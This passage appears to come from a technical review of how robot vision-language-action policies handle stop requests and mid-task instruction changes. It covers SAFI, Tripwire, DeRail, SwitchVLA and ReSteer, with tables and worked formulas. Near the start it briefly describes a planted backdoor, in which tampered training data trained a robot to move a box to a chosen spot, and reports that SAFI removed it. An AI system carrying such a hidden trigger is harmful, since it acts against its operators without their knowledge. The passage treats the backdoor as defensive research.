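Liu and colleagues tested 11 prohibited tasks across LIBERO-Goal, LIBERO-Spatial (which varies where objects are) and LIBERO-Object (which varies which objects appear). Averaged over the three suites, the original policy completed the prohibited task after 99.7% of takeovers, and SAFI completed it after 1.3%. The researchers recorded no drops or falls with SAFI, compared with a rate of 12.1% for the original policy, although many of the original policy's "drops" were the robot letting an item fall into the basket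 where it belonged.

SAFI also worked against a planted attack, in which tampered training data had taught the robot to move a particular box to a chosen spot when it saw the box. The compromised policy did this after 87.5% of takeovers. SAFI reduced that to zero, as did RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations.

The researchers then removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered.

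| Training | Prohibited task completed after takeover, Spatial / Object (%) | Permitted tasks completed, Spatial / Object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAFI | 3.4 / 0.3 | 96.9 / 93.1 |
| No hold-still examples | 99.7 / 100.0 | 98.3 / 96.7 |
| No examples of permitted tasks | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Hold-still examples only from before the gripper closes | 100.0 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 93.1 |
| Same number of hold-still examples, spread over the whole task | 0.6 / 0.6 | 98.1 / 93.6 |
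| Hold-still examples only from after the gripper closes | 0.0 / 0.0 | 95.8 / 95.0 |

The fourth and fifth rows are the most informative, because they suggest that a robot has to practise stopping mid-task to learn to do it. When all the hold-still examples came from the beginning of the task, the robot learned not to start but finished nearly every task that was already under way. Spreading the same number of examples across the whole task almost eliminated the problem.

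That may help explain why the "remain still" training in *DeRail* failed, but it can't be the whole explanation, because those demonstrations covered arm positions throughout the workspace and the instruction to stop usually arrived before the robot had grasped anything. A bigger difference may be that the policy in *DeRail* had to learn to stop when two words replaced the previous instruction. In SAFI, the instruction for the wine bottle always means "hold still", from the first step to the last, so the policy never has to detect a change.

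The main limit of SAFI as evidence about revised instructions is that a takeover changes the policy in control but leaves the instruction as it was. If a user said "stop", some other part of the robot would have to recognize the request and load the edited policy, then reload the original if the user said "carry on". Each edit also covers a single task, so a robot with ten tasks might need ten edited policies.

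Holding still is safe only for some tasks. A robot that freezes while pouring water, for example, will keep pouring. Before training, Liu and colleagues had a simple script freeze the arm partway through each candidate task, and they used only tasks where freezing prevented completion and did not cause a drop or a fall, so the 1.3% figure comes from tasks already known to suit holding. They acknowledge that an unstable object may call for a controlled movement instead, such as putting it down, which SAFI does not yet teach.

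The robot can also lose its hold on an object over time. Nearly all of SAFI's remaining failures involved one task, moving a bowl that sat between a plate and a ramekin (a small dish). After mid-task takeovers, the robot completed this task in 27.5% of trials within 220 steps and in 37.5% within 440. Between those two points, the share of trials in which the gripper was still touching the bowl fell from 72.5% to 32.5%. In the other three Spatial tasks, the robot kept its grip throughout. These results come from simulation, with one model and one training seed.

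### Stops enforced from outside the policy

A robot's software can also stop the arm by blocking the policy's actions, so the policy doesn't need to have learned how to stop.

*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses two models on a humanoid robot, one listening while the other acts. When the user says "stop", the listening model produces a halt marker. Ordinary software then ends the loop that generates actions and sends the robot a final halt command.

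The robot stopped in all 30 emergency-stop trials. When asked to switch tasks, it did so in 28 of 30 trials. In the other two, the listening model mistook the request for conversation and only replied to it. The same kind of mistake could keep the robot from stopping, because a learned model has to recognize the stop request. Fine-tuning raised that model's rate of correct stop responses from 0% to 100%.

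*VITA-E* reports no stopping time or distance, so its 100% success rate is little evidence of safety. The only delay it reports is for spoken answers, which took 2.26 seconds on average. If a stop took as long, an arm moving at the average speed in the *DeRail* test would travel almost 19 cm before halting.

*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) measures the delay, but its robot stops in response to what its cameras show, not what the user says. A language-model agent supervises the policy and writes a short program, the tripwire, that checks for particular events, such as a person coming close. When one occurs, the software halts the policy, even in the middle of an action chunk, and holds the arm still while the agent decides what to do. On a real arm, each check took 0.24 seconds on average, whereas a decision by the agent took 4.3 seconds, so the arm stops about four seconds sooner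 than if it waited for the agent to decide.

In 40 trials with that arm, a person either blocked its path or took away the mug or towel it was handling and later returned it. In 25 of these trials, the arm waited, carried on once the way was clear and completed the task without touching the person. The same π0.5 policies running without supervision did this in 1 trial. When the agent could step in only between actions, the arm did this in 5 trials.

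Robots can also stop too readily. In simulation, Chen and colleagues tried a fixed rule that held the robot still whenever a person was within 0.6 metres. Under this rule, the robot avoided contact in 86.0% of episodes but completed only 16.1% of its tasks. When the agent could rewrite its tripwire, the robot avoided contact in 81.3% of episodes and completed 38.7% of its tasks.

Industrial machines have long had stops that don't depend on a program interpreting a request. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories:

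- Category 0 cuts the power to the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1 and to override every other function. The holds in SAFI and *Tripwire* are closest to category 2, because the motors keep holding the arm in place. They would be useful for an instruction like "hold on a moment", but neither could replace an emergency stop button. The spoken stop in *VITA-E* couldn't replace one either, however reliable it becomes, because the system has to interpret speech before it can act.

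### What a stop leaves undecided

An outside stop can halt the arm without determining what happens to the object in its gripper. If the stop cuts the power, a gripper that locks mechanically or closes with a spring will keep its hold, while one that needs power or air pressure to stay closed may drop the object. If the power stays on, the robot can keep holding the object, which is fine for a mug but unsafe for a pan over a flame.

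One solution is to label each of a robot's skills in advance by when it may stop. In *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026), a household robot can interrupt some skills immediately and others only at the next safe point, and it must finish the rest before a new request takes effect. On a humanoid robot, the system interrupted skills at the right moment in every trial. This approach suits a change of plan better than an emergency, since a person whose sleeve is caught can't wait for the next safe point. Someone must also identify the safe points beforehand, which is harder for a VLA that produces a continuous stream of motion than for a robot with a fixed list of skills.

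After a stop, the software also has to keep blocking the policy's actions until the user gives a new instruction. Experiments by Jang and colleagues suggest that if the software halts the arm, clears the instruction and lets the policy run again, the robot will soon start moving, possibly to do something nobody asked for.

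## Why do robot policies carry on with the old task?

The simplest explanation is that robot policies ignore language and act only on what their cameras show. Researchers have tested this by giving a policy an unexpected instruction at the start of an episode, before the arm has moved, and the result depends on the scene.

Policies follow language closely in LIBERO-Goal. Its tasks share a scene, so a researcher can load one task's starting arrangement and give the policy the instruction for another. Xie and Alanwar (2026) did this with OpenVLA-OFT in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, and the policy completed the instructed task in 97% of trials. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports the same test on newer VLAs such as X-VLA and MolmoAct2, with 500 episodes for each. These models completed the instructed task in 75.8% to 98.8% of episodes and never completed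 the task that the arrangement came from.

LIBERO-Object gives nearly the opposite result. Each layout has only one task, so a policy can identify the task from the layout. OpenVLA-OFT never completed a swapped task in such scenes. When Jiang and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, four other models (π0.5, GR00T N1.7, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA) still went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, as Jang and colleagues report. π0.5 did somewhat better in Xie and Alanwar's test, where it followed the swapped instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither task in 42%.

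A lack of language ability can't explain this difference. Xie and Alanwar trained a single policy on both kinds of scene, and it followed the swapped instruction in 98% of trials where only language identified the task and in 0% of trials where the layout identified it.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CF, a benchmark built around such conflicts. Each of its 50 tasks pairs a familiar layout with a counterfactual instruction, one that the robot could carry out there but that rarely or never appeared in its fine-tuning for that layout. The researchers recorded whether the robot touched the right object, whether it completed the named task, and whether it did the layout's usual task instead.

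| Policy (% of episodes) | Touched the named object | Completed the named task | Touched the usual object | Completed the usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

Not having learned the necessary movement could explain why a policy fails at the named task, but not why OpenVLA-OFT went on to complete the usual task in more than three-quarters of episodes. When Fang and colleagues removed the usual object from one group of 15 scenes and kept the instructions the same, average success at the named task across the three models doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. Having less clutter on the table may account for some of the gain, but the policies could evidently do many of these tasks once the usual object was gone.

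Policies that follow language at the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode stop following it as the episode goes on. *Heed* (2026) tests a version of GR00T N1.7 that solved 81 and 82 of 100 episodes in two runs when it had the instruction from the first step. It then changes the instruction partway through, using 12 pairs of tasks and 360 episodes for each switching time. When the change came after a tenth of the median task time, the robot completed only the new task in 123 episodes and only the old one in 57. After a quarter of that time, the counts were 15 and 143. After 85% of it, they were 0 and 322.

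A likely reason is that the arm's own movement makes the old task visible in the images. At the start of a LIBERO-Goal episode, the table looks the same for all ten tasks, so the policy needs the instruction to choose between them. Once the gripper is on its way to the bowl, the images suggest a bowl task. The policy can then work out a task without reading the instruction, much as it can at the start of a LIBERO-Object episode.

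### One instruction per demonstration

Chen and colleagues, who devised the steerability score, trace the problem to the way people collect robot data. Each demonstration has a single instruction throughout. When the demonstrator's gripper is next to the bowl, the instruction almost always mentions the bowl and the recorded action is almost always to grasp it. The policy can therefore predict the action from the gripper's position alone. The data contain no example of a gripper next to the bowl with the instruction "turn on the stove", so training never penalizes the policy for grasping the bowl in that situation.

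Chen and colleagues measure how much language matters in a given state with conditional mutual information:

I(A; L | S = s) = H(A | S = s) − H(A | S = s, L).

Here A is the robot's next action, L is the instruction and s is the current state. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the action is certain and 1 when two actions are equally likely. The formula measures how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action.

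Suppose a robot can move left or right, and a user is equally likely to give either of two instructions.

- If one instruction makes "left" 90% likely and the other makes it 10% likely, then "left" has a 50% chance overall, and the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing the instruction reduces it to 0.47 bits. The mutual information is the difference, 0.53 bits.
- If the instructions make "left" 90% and 85% likely, the uncertainty is 0.544 bits without the instruction and 0.539 bits with it. The mutual information is only about 0.004 bits, so the robot will usually go left whatever the user asks for.

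Chen and colleagues prove that a policy can't be steerable in a state where this mutual information is too low. If a switch requires the two instructions to shift the robot's action probabilities by at least ε, the mutual information in that state must be at least ½ε² nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the 90% and 10% example, ε is 0.8, so the minimum is 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. The actual figure, 0.53 bits, is above that minimum.

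High mutual information is necessary but not sufficient for steerability in this sense. A robot that goes right when told to go left, and left when told to go right, also scores 0.53 bits. So does one that always starts in the correct direction but then fails to grasp anything. The measure covers only how much the next actions differ between instructions, not whether they are correct or complete the task.

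Mutual information between instruction and action is necessary for switching tasks only if the two tasks need different actions at that moment. "Put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" both begin with reaching for the bowl. At that stage, a good policy would act almost identically under either instruction, so the mutual information would be close to zero, yet the policy could still switch easily.

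The measure tracks steerability fairly well. Chen and colleagues estimated it by sampling actions under different instructions in the same state, which requires no rollouts. Across several models and training methods, its correlation with the steerability score was 0.74, so it accounts for slightly more than half of the variation. Among variants of π0.5, the correlation was above 0.9. Policies whose actions depend more on language therefore also tend to switch better, but comparing whole policies in this way can't establish that the training data caused the difference.

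Two training experiments provide more direct evidence. Xie and Alanwar added a visual tag that identified the task in every training image. The policy never learned to use the tag, which they attribute to the instruction already being enough to fit the data. In LIBERO-Object, where the layout alone is enough to fit the data, OpenVLA-OFT does not use the instruction. Policies trained by imitation seem unlikely to learn to use a cue that the demonstrations make redundant.

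Fang and colleagues weakened the link between language and action by deleting the instruction from a random share of π0.5's training examples. On LIBERO-CF tasks involving background objects, success at the named task fell from 24.4% to 3.7%, and completion of the usual task rose from 56.9% to 86.5%. This happened even though the retrained policy ran with a correction designed to amplify the instruction's effect.

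### What the robot sees

Chen and colleagues' account predicts that the robot's current position is enough to keep the policy on the old task. *DeRail* uses the term "trajectory prior" for this learned tendency to continue whatever task the current state suggests.

The researchers replaced one input at a time from the start of each episode to find out which inputs matter most. They swapped the camera images for a uniform colour, changed the instruction to "remain still", or froze the readings of the gripper's position at their initial values. The table shows how often each policy still completed the original task. Every column except the LIBERO-Goal column is an average over four LIBERO suites. π0.5 and LingBot-VA don't take separate position readings.

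| Policy (success, %) | Normal inputs | Blank images | "Remain still", all suites | "Remain still", LIBERO-Goal only | Frozen position readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 0.0 | 60.3 | 9.2 | 41.7 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 1.7 | 19.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 1.9 | 55.6 | 12.8 | n/a |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 4.2 | 86.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 0.1 | 58.7 | 9.8 | n/a |

*DeRail* takes the contrast between blanking the images and replacing the instruction as evidence that vision strongly influences these policies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because blank images hide where everything is as well as which task the scene suggests. Even a policy that followed its instructions perfectly would fail if it couldn't see. The few successes with blank images were mostly accidents in which π0 or π0.5 drifted into the stove knob and turned it.

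The two "remain still" columns are more informative. When its instruction was replaced with "remain still", OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 96.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes but only 9.2% of LIBERO-Goal episodes. The LIBERO-Goal figure is close to the 10% that a robot would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. Fang and colleagues got almost the same results, 98.2% on LIBERO-Object and 10.0% on LIBERO-Goal, when they removed the instruction altogether.

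That 9.2% rises sharply once the arm has moved. In a separate *DeRail* experiment, OpenVLA-OFT took 25 actions toward one of three LIBERO-Goal tasks before the researchers changed the instruction to "remain still". The robot completed the original task in 90% to 100% of trials. When they also moved the gripper up to 3 cm in a random direction, it still did so in 88% to 100%. One of the three tasks, turning on the stove, is weak evidence, because Xie and Alanwar found that OpenVLA-OFT often turns on the stove when its instruction is meaningless. But the rates for the other two, opening a drawer and putting cream cheese in a bowl, were 88% to 98%. After little more than a second of movement, the scene gave the policy nearly all the information that the instruction had provided at the start.

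The researchers also tried to identify which part of the image makes the policy continue the old task. They used the "remain still" trials in which OpenVLA-OFT was partway to a bowl and lifted it anyway, and changed what the policy could see.

| What the policy saw | Bowl lifted |
|---|---|
| Normal camera images | 20 of 20 |
| Only the robot and the bowl | 17 of 20 |
| Both cameras frozen at their initial images | 0 of 20 |
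| Robot hidden in the main view, wrist camera frozen | 0 of 20 |

In the second row, the masking removed the background, the other objects and even the plate that the bowl was supposed to go on. Seeing the gripper near the bowl was still usually enough to trigger the policy's grasp.

The two zeros are harder to interpret. Removing cues about the robot's position may have removed what prompted the policy to grasp, but it may also have left the policy unable to guide its gripper, since frozen images don't show whether the arm is getting closer. *DeRail* acknowledges that these changes also affect visual feedback. Running the same frozen views with the original bowl instruction would help separate the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include that test.

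Changing the arm's actual position avoids this difficulty because the cameras can keep working normally. The researchers started the arm 5 or 10 cm above its usual position and gave the same instruction as in the bowl trials, "remain still". The robot lifted no bowls and headed for a different object. In all 40 trials, the gripper ended up closest to the path that demonstrators had followed to turn on the stove.

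This effect doesn't require an earlier task. *DeRail* also tested 42 starting positions in which the gripper was much closer to the usual paths of a few tasks than to those of the others. The robot hadn't begun any task, and its instruction never changed. Across the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 25.5% of episodes, π0 in 30.2% and π0.5 in 74.0%, although all three score above 95% from the standard positions. Part of this drop could be due to unfamiliar arm poses. A set of equally unusual positions that favoured no particular task would have been a useful control.

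Attention weights offer some further evidence. These numbers show how strongly a model draws on each patch of an image when it computes its output. *DeRail* examined the last language layer of OpenVLA-OFT and measured how far the weights moved when only the instruction changed. If p and q are the distributions of attention over the image patches under two instructions, the shift is

½ Σ |p_j − q_j|,

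where j runs over the patches. A value of 0 means that the model attends to the same places under both instructions, and 1 means that the places don't overlap at all. Over 12 changes of instruction, the average shift in the main camera view was 0.156 at the start of the episode and 0.084 after 24 steps, a fall of 46%. In the wrist camera view, it fell by 55%, from 0.162 to 0.074.

The shift got smaller in all 12 comparisons and in both views. But these comparisons cover only four tasks, with one recorded run each, and a model can attend to an object without acting on it. The attention results are consistent with a trajectory prior, but the trials in which position alone changed the robot's behaviour are stronger evidence for it.

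### Where task differences shrink inside π0.5

A policy could fail to respond because it doesn't process the new instruction properly, or because it processes the instruction but doesn't turn it into different movements. *DeRail* looked for the point of failure inside π0.5. In this model, an 18-layer language backbone processes the images and the instruction, then an 18-layer action expert produces the robot's movements by refining random noise in ten rounds.

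The researchers took two moments from one run in which the robot was reaching for a wine bottle. At step 10 it was still approaching, and at step 25 it was close to the bottle. At each moment, they gave the model four different instructions and kept the images, the robot's state and the starting noise the same. They then calculated how far apart the four sets of internal values were:

D = the average over all six pairs of RMS(h_i − h_j) / √[(RMS(h_i)² + RMS(h_j)²) / 2].

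Each h is the list of internal values under one instruction, and RMS is the root mean square, a measure of typical size. D is 0 if the instruction makes no difference to these values, and about 1.4 if the two lists are unrelated but have the same typical size.

| Where in π0.5 | D at step 10 | D at step 25 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language backbone, words for the object | 0.782 | 0.740 | 95% |
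| Language backbone, line break after the instruction | 0.551 | 0.497 | 90% |
| Action expert, first round | 0.250 | 0.039 | 16% |
| Action expert, last round | 0.737 | 0.141 | 19% |

The differences between tasks remain almost intact in the language backbone but mostly disappear in the action expert. The line break is better evidence of this than the object words because it is identical in every instruction, so any difference in its internal values must come from the model having processed the words around it. The internal values for "bottle" and "bowl" would differ even if the model did nothing useful with those words, since they are different inputs.

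This result comes from only eight states, which the researchers picked from 72 before looking at the internal values, and the figures in the table come from just one pair of states. A second run showed the same general pattern. At step 25, the robot's movements under the four instructions were already hard to tell apart, so the differences had to shrink somewhere, and the trace suggests where. The researchers measured the internal values without altering them, so they haven't shown that restoring the lost differences would make the robot switch. Other policies may lose the instruction at a different point. In OpenVLA-OFT, for example, the change in attention appears in the language layers.

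An instruction can affect a policy's calculations without deciding what the robot does. Fang and colleagues describe the balance with a form of Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) × P(l | a, o).

The left side is the probability of action a given the camera images o and the instruction l. It is proportional to how likely the action is given the images alone, multiplied by how well the instruction fits the action.

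Suppose the robot can go for the bowl or the stove, and the instruction "turn on the stove" fits the stove movement four times as well. At the start of the episode, the images favour neither, so the robot heads for the stove with a probability of 80%. When the gripper is near the bowl, the images might make the bowl 95% likely. The same instruction then raises the chance of heading for the stove from 5% to only about 17%. Language has exactly the same strength in both cases, but in the second it has a much stronger prior to overcome. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic, and real policies don't calculate the two terms separately.)

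The results in *DeRail* give little support to the idea that policies carry on with the old task only because language affects their actions too weakly. The paper tested a method from Fang and colleagues that compares the actions a policy predicts with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. This helped π0.5 at all four switching steps, raising its success at step 25 from 34.4% to 41.1%, but the results for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 were mixed. OpenVLA-OFT, for instance, rose from 12.2% to 16.7% at step 20 but fell from 41.1% to 35.6% at step 10. With only 90 rollouts per figure, some of these changes may be chance.

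### Outdated actions and past inputs

Leftover actions from the current chunk can also briefly keep the old task going. With OpenVLA-OFT's eight-action chunks, at 20 steps a second, a user who speaks just after a chunk begins will see up to 0.4 seconds of outdated motion. Averaged over when the user speaks, it is about 0.2 seconds. In the *DeRail* tests on LIBERO, π0 and π0.5 carry out five actions at a time, or 0.25 seconds of motion, and LingBot-VA carries out up to 16, or 0.8 seconds.

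The policy also needs time to compute its next chunk. π0 took about 0.10 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor in the *DeRail* tests, and π0.5 took 0.08 seconds in Fang and colleagues' trials on a physical robot. A simulator can pause during this computation, but a physical robot may keep moving.

If OpenVLA-OFT also needed 0.1 seconds, the total delay could reach half a second. At the arm's average speed in the "remain still" test, about 8 cm a second, the gripper would travel another 4 cm toward the old object. Half a second is ten steps, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate in *DeRail* falls by more than two-thirds between steps 10 and 20. A short delay could therefore mean that the policy probably fails at a switch it might otherwise have managed.

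But outdated actions can't explain the failures in *DeRail*, because the software discards the old chunk of actions when the instruction changes. It also clears LingBot-VA's stored record of earlier images and actions. A robot whose software lets old chunks finish would probably do worse.

Policies that do keep a record of the past have another problem, which imitation learning researchers knew about long before VLAs. Demonstrators move smoothly, so each recorded action closely resembles the one before it. A policy that receives or can infer its own recent actions may score well in training by repeating them. A driving policy trained this way might stay stopped after the light turns green, because in its training data a car that was stationary at one moment was nearly always stationary at the next. A robot arm policy with the same flaw would tend to keep moving the arm toward the old object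 after the user names a new one.

This habit could make switching harder for policies with memory. *DeRail* doesn't measure this effect, because it gives no results with LingBot-VA's memory left in place. But memory can't be the complete explanation, because the policies in *DeRail*'s main CALVIN test never receive the old instruction or act on it, and they still fail in at least three-quarters of episodes.

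## What training data teach a robot policy to switch tasks?

An ordinary demonstration never requires a policy to check its instruction halfway through a task, so researchers have tried adding examples that do. Chen and colleagues, who devised the steerability score, want the training data to include two examples for the same state s:

(s, instruction i, action for task i) and (s, instruction j, action for task j).

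Suppose two training examples have identical camera images, with the gripper next to the bowl. One example pairs "put the bowl on the stove" with grasping the bowl, and the other pairs "turn on the stove" with moving away toward the knob. The policy can predict both actions only by using the instruction.

Li and colleagues, who ran the soup trials, prove that adding more ordinary demonstrations can't do the same job. Suppose that once the robot has committed to a task, its state x reveals the demonstrator's instruction, g(x). Take any policy π and make a deaf copy that, in those states, ignores the real instruction and acts as if it were g(x). In ordinary demonstrations the real instruction always is g(x), so the two policies make the same predictions and have the same training loss:

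J(π_deaf) = J(π).

However many such demonstrations there are, the loss doesn't favor a policy that responds to a revised instruction over one that ignores it. The proof assumes that the state reveals the task at a sharp point, but in real data this happens gradually. It also shows only that the loss does nothing to prevent a policy that ignores revisions, not that training must produce one.

Both instructions also have to make sense in the same scene. The LangSwitch dataset from *Imagining Recovery* (2026) contains 1,000 scripted demonstrations of each of five skills, all performed on the same simulated table with four coloured cubes and two bins. Some of its switches keep the same cube but reverse the goal, so the result of the old task contradicts the new instruction.

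### New endings for old recordings

Contrasting examples can be made from existing recordings. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this mainly to train robots that drive around buildings and outdoor spaces. It cuts each recorded drive into simple pieces, such as "turn left" or "go forward". At each boundary, a vision-language model generates an alternative instruction the robot could have followed there, such as "turn right at the orange table", and the simple command that would begin it. A separate policy, trained on simple commands, then generates an action chunk for that command. Each recording then has several possible endings, each with its own instruction.

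Training on these endings raised success by 27% across 27 instructions in three environments. The paper also describes the success rate as doubling, so the 27% must mean percentage points. The gain was similar for a robot arm picking out objects among distractors. These results are for detailed instructions, not instructions changed mid-task. The new endings are only one action chunk long, and Glossop and colleagues acknowledge that the data lack examples of what to do in the states the robot reaches next.

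### Playing a demonstration backwards

In *SwitchVLA*, Li and colleagues create examples of task switching from ordinary demonstrations, without recording any switches. They first label whether the gripper is touching an object at each moment. OpenAI's GPT-4o classifies one wrist-camera image every three seconds, and software combines these classifications with the gripper's opening, fills in the moments between and smooths out isolated errors. People checked 1,000 images from each task and found that 80.7% of the labels were correct on average, ranging from 60.6% for sliding open a cabinet to 91.7% for putting a lemon on a plate.

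For each training example, the software picks a moment t from a demonstration and either keeps the demonstration's instruction or pretends that the user has just replaced it with another. The model receives the previous and current instructions along with the contact label. It learns to predict K actions, which depend on the situation:

| Situation | Mode | Actions to predict |
|---|---|---|
| The current instruction matches the demonstration | Forward | The demonstrator's next actions, a(t+1) to a(t+K) |
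| The instruction has changed and the gripper is touching something | Rollback | The demonstrator's previous actions in reverse, a(t−1) to a(t−K) |
| The instruction has changed and the gripper is touching nothing | Advance | A straight line, in joint angles, to the average starting pose for the new task |

(The paper's algorithm listing swaps the contact conditions for rollback and advance, but this is presumably a misprint, since the main text matches the table.)

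In the cookie-box example, the robot therefore puts the box back, moves to the pose from which lemon demonstrations usually start, and then fetches the lemon. The middle step returns the robot to a pose covered by its training data for the new task.

| Setting (SwitchVLA success, %) | No switch | Early | Mid | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 93.0 | 93.5 | 50.9 | 68.7 |
| Physical robots, workstation 1 | 95.9 | 99.3 | 95.1 | 75.0 |
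| Physical robots, workstation 2 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 96.5 | 94.4 |

In the same simulation, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT passed fewer than half as many switches as SwitchVLA at every stage. Most of SwitchVLA's improvement seems to come from the contact information. In physical-robot trials of two task pairs, a version without contact states or behaviour modes passed 0% of mid switches. Adding the contact state raised this to 95.8%, and also training the model to predict its behaviour mode raised it to 100%.

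SwitchVLA's mid-switch success rate in simulation varies widely between task pairs. It averages 86% on the three pairs that end with turning on the stove and 33% on the other six. The stove knob may be an easier target because it stays in place whatever the robot has done with the first task's object. In the switch from putting cream cheese in a bowl to pushing a plate, SwitchVLA passed 1 of 12 trials, while π0 passed 7.

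Li and colleagues list twice the switch from putting the wine bottle on the cabinet to pushing the plate. When the switch comes late, the success rate is 41.7% in one entry and 100% in the other. Each entry covers 12 trials, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and one entry may describe a different pair.

SwitchVLA completed chains of six tasks, which require five mid switches in a row, in 50.0% of trials in simulation and 54.2% on physical robots. But it never completed either of the two other simulated chains in the paper's appendix. It finished the fifth task in 58.3% of trials on one and 33.3% on the other, then failed the last switch every time. The chain in the main results was probably easier than most, because only about 3% of trials would get through all five switches if each succeeded at the average rate of 50.9%.

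### Does reversing an action undo it?

Reversal works well for simple pick-and-place tasks. SwitchVLA's actions are target joint positions, so playing them backwards retraces the arm's path. The gripper opens where it originally closed, leaving the object roughly where it started.

Many other actions can't be undone by reversing the robot's motion. If a robot pushes a plate across a table and then reverses, the plate usually stays where it is. Reversing a pour doesn't put the water back in the jug. SwitchVLA still passed at least 91.7% of mid switches away from pushing a plate on the physical robots, which suggests that the test required the robot to back away, not to restore the scene.

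Even with pick-and-place, the policy may lack the information to return an object to its starting place. During training, the reversed actions come from a recording that shows where the demonstrator picked the object up. During a real task, the policy receives the current images, the joint positions, the two instructions and the contact state, but no record of the arm's path. If a lemon could have come from either side of the table, an image of the robot holding it over a plate may not show which side it came from.

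The advance mode relies on the space between the two poses being empty, because a straight line in joint angles doesn't avoid obstacles such as a bottle. The mode can also leave the robot unable to do the next task for other reasons. At workstation 1, SwitchVLA failed all 24 late switches from opening the cabinet to fetching either the lemon or a bottle of Coke, but passed all 12 from the cabinet to the cookie box.

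Li and colleagues acknowledge that contact is only a rough guide to progress and that three modes may be too few for ambiguous requests.

### Building a path between two tasks

Chen and colleagues' method, ReSteer, skips the return to a starting pose and teaches the robot to move directly from the old task's path to the new one's. It has six steps:

1. Label each state in the demonstrations as pre-grasp, transport or place, using the gripper's opening, its distance from the object and the object's height.
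2. Choose a state s from the old task, favouring states where the instruction has least effect on the policy's actions, as measured by conditional mutual information.
3. Among states with the same label in the new task's demonstrations, find the one that takes the shortest movement to reach, s′.
4. Move the arm in a straight line from s to s′ and continue with the new task from there. On a physical robot, the existing policy does this part, and the researchers keep only the successful runs.
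5. Fine-tune the policy on these switches together with ordinary demonstrations, in a ratio of three to one.
6. Have the new policy attempt more switches, then fine-tune it again on its own successes.

This gives the policy practice at reaching a task from the awkward positions that Wang and colleagues call task islands. But matching states by stage leaves out the step of putting down an object the robot already holds. If the robot is carrying a bowl when the user asks for the wine bottle, the rule matches it to a transport state from the bottle demonstrations. The gripper holds the bottle in all of those states, so moving to one would only carry the bowl along the bottle's path. The rule is much better suited to changing the destination of the same object. Chen and colleagues also warn that some switches are unsafe, such as one that makes a robot release an object over a fragile surface.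 They suggest that future systems check for unsafe switches and then wait or ask the user.

On LIBERO-Goal, the generated switches alone raised π0.5's steerability score by 8.8 percentage points. The full method raised it by about 11 points, from 0.403 to roughly 0.51, so the policy still failed about half of all switches. The gain ranged from 5.1 points when the robot switched away from putting the bowl on the cabinet to 14.3 points when it switched away from turning on the stove. Late switches improved more than earlier ones. On three tasks in a LIBERO-Object scene, switching success rose from 25.8% to 44.1%.

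Chen and colleagues also tested a version of CAST. It improved steerability, but less than ReSteer did, which they attribute to CAST not showing the robot a complete path to the new goal. Their version took its short action snippets from ReSteer's generated motions, so both methods drew on similar movements. The comparison therefore tests short snippets against complete paths, rather than the original CAST procedure, in which a vision-language model proposes the new instructions.

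The evidence for choosing states by mutual information is weaker. In simulation, this method gave steadier gains than random sampling as the amount of training data grew. On a physical robot, with 50 training trajectories for each method, the success rate on one task switch was 80% when states were chosen by mutual information and 75% when they were sampled randomly.

### What happened in the kitchen trials?

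ReSteer's gains were larger in the mock kitchen, but the paper's figures don't agree with one another. The preprint, from March 2026, and the version published at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference that July both put switching success with ReSteer at 73%. Neither this figure nor the overall rates already given for π0.5 with and without ordinary fine-tuning match the results for individual switches:

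| Switch (success, %) | Original π0.5 | Ordinary fine-tuning | ReSteer, preprint | ReSteer, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close oven → bowl on shelf, before grasping | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Bowl on shelf → close oven, before grasping | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Tea bag in drawer → bowl on shelf, before grasping | 0 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Bowl on shelf → bowl in sink, while carrying the bowl | 20 | 80 | 80 | 100 |
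| Close oven → tea bag in drawer, in the final stage | 0 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| Average of these rows | 24 | 40 | 84 | 93 |
| Figure in the text | 7 | 33 | 73 | 73 |

The text refers to three switching scenarios rather than five, but no three rows give both 7% for the original policy and 33% for the fine-tuned one. Chen and colleagues did not run self-refinement on the physical robot for the preprint. For the published version, they applied it to the two weakest switches, whose success rates rose, but the 73% in the text did not change. By any of these figures, ReSteer slightly more than doubles the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning, but its absolute success rate is much less certain.

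Chen and colleagues say ordinary fine-tuning causes a "specialization pathology", in which the policy learns to rely on its state and ignore changes of instruction. The individual results only partly support this. After fine-tuning, success fell from 100% to 0% on one switch but rose on the other four. The 100% is odd because the original π0.5 put the bowl on the shelf in only 20% of trials when that was its first instruction. The robot may have been in an unusually favourable position after starting toward the oven.

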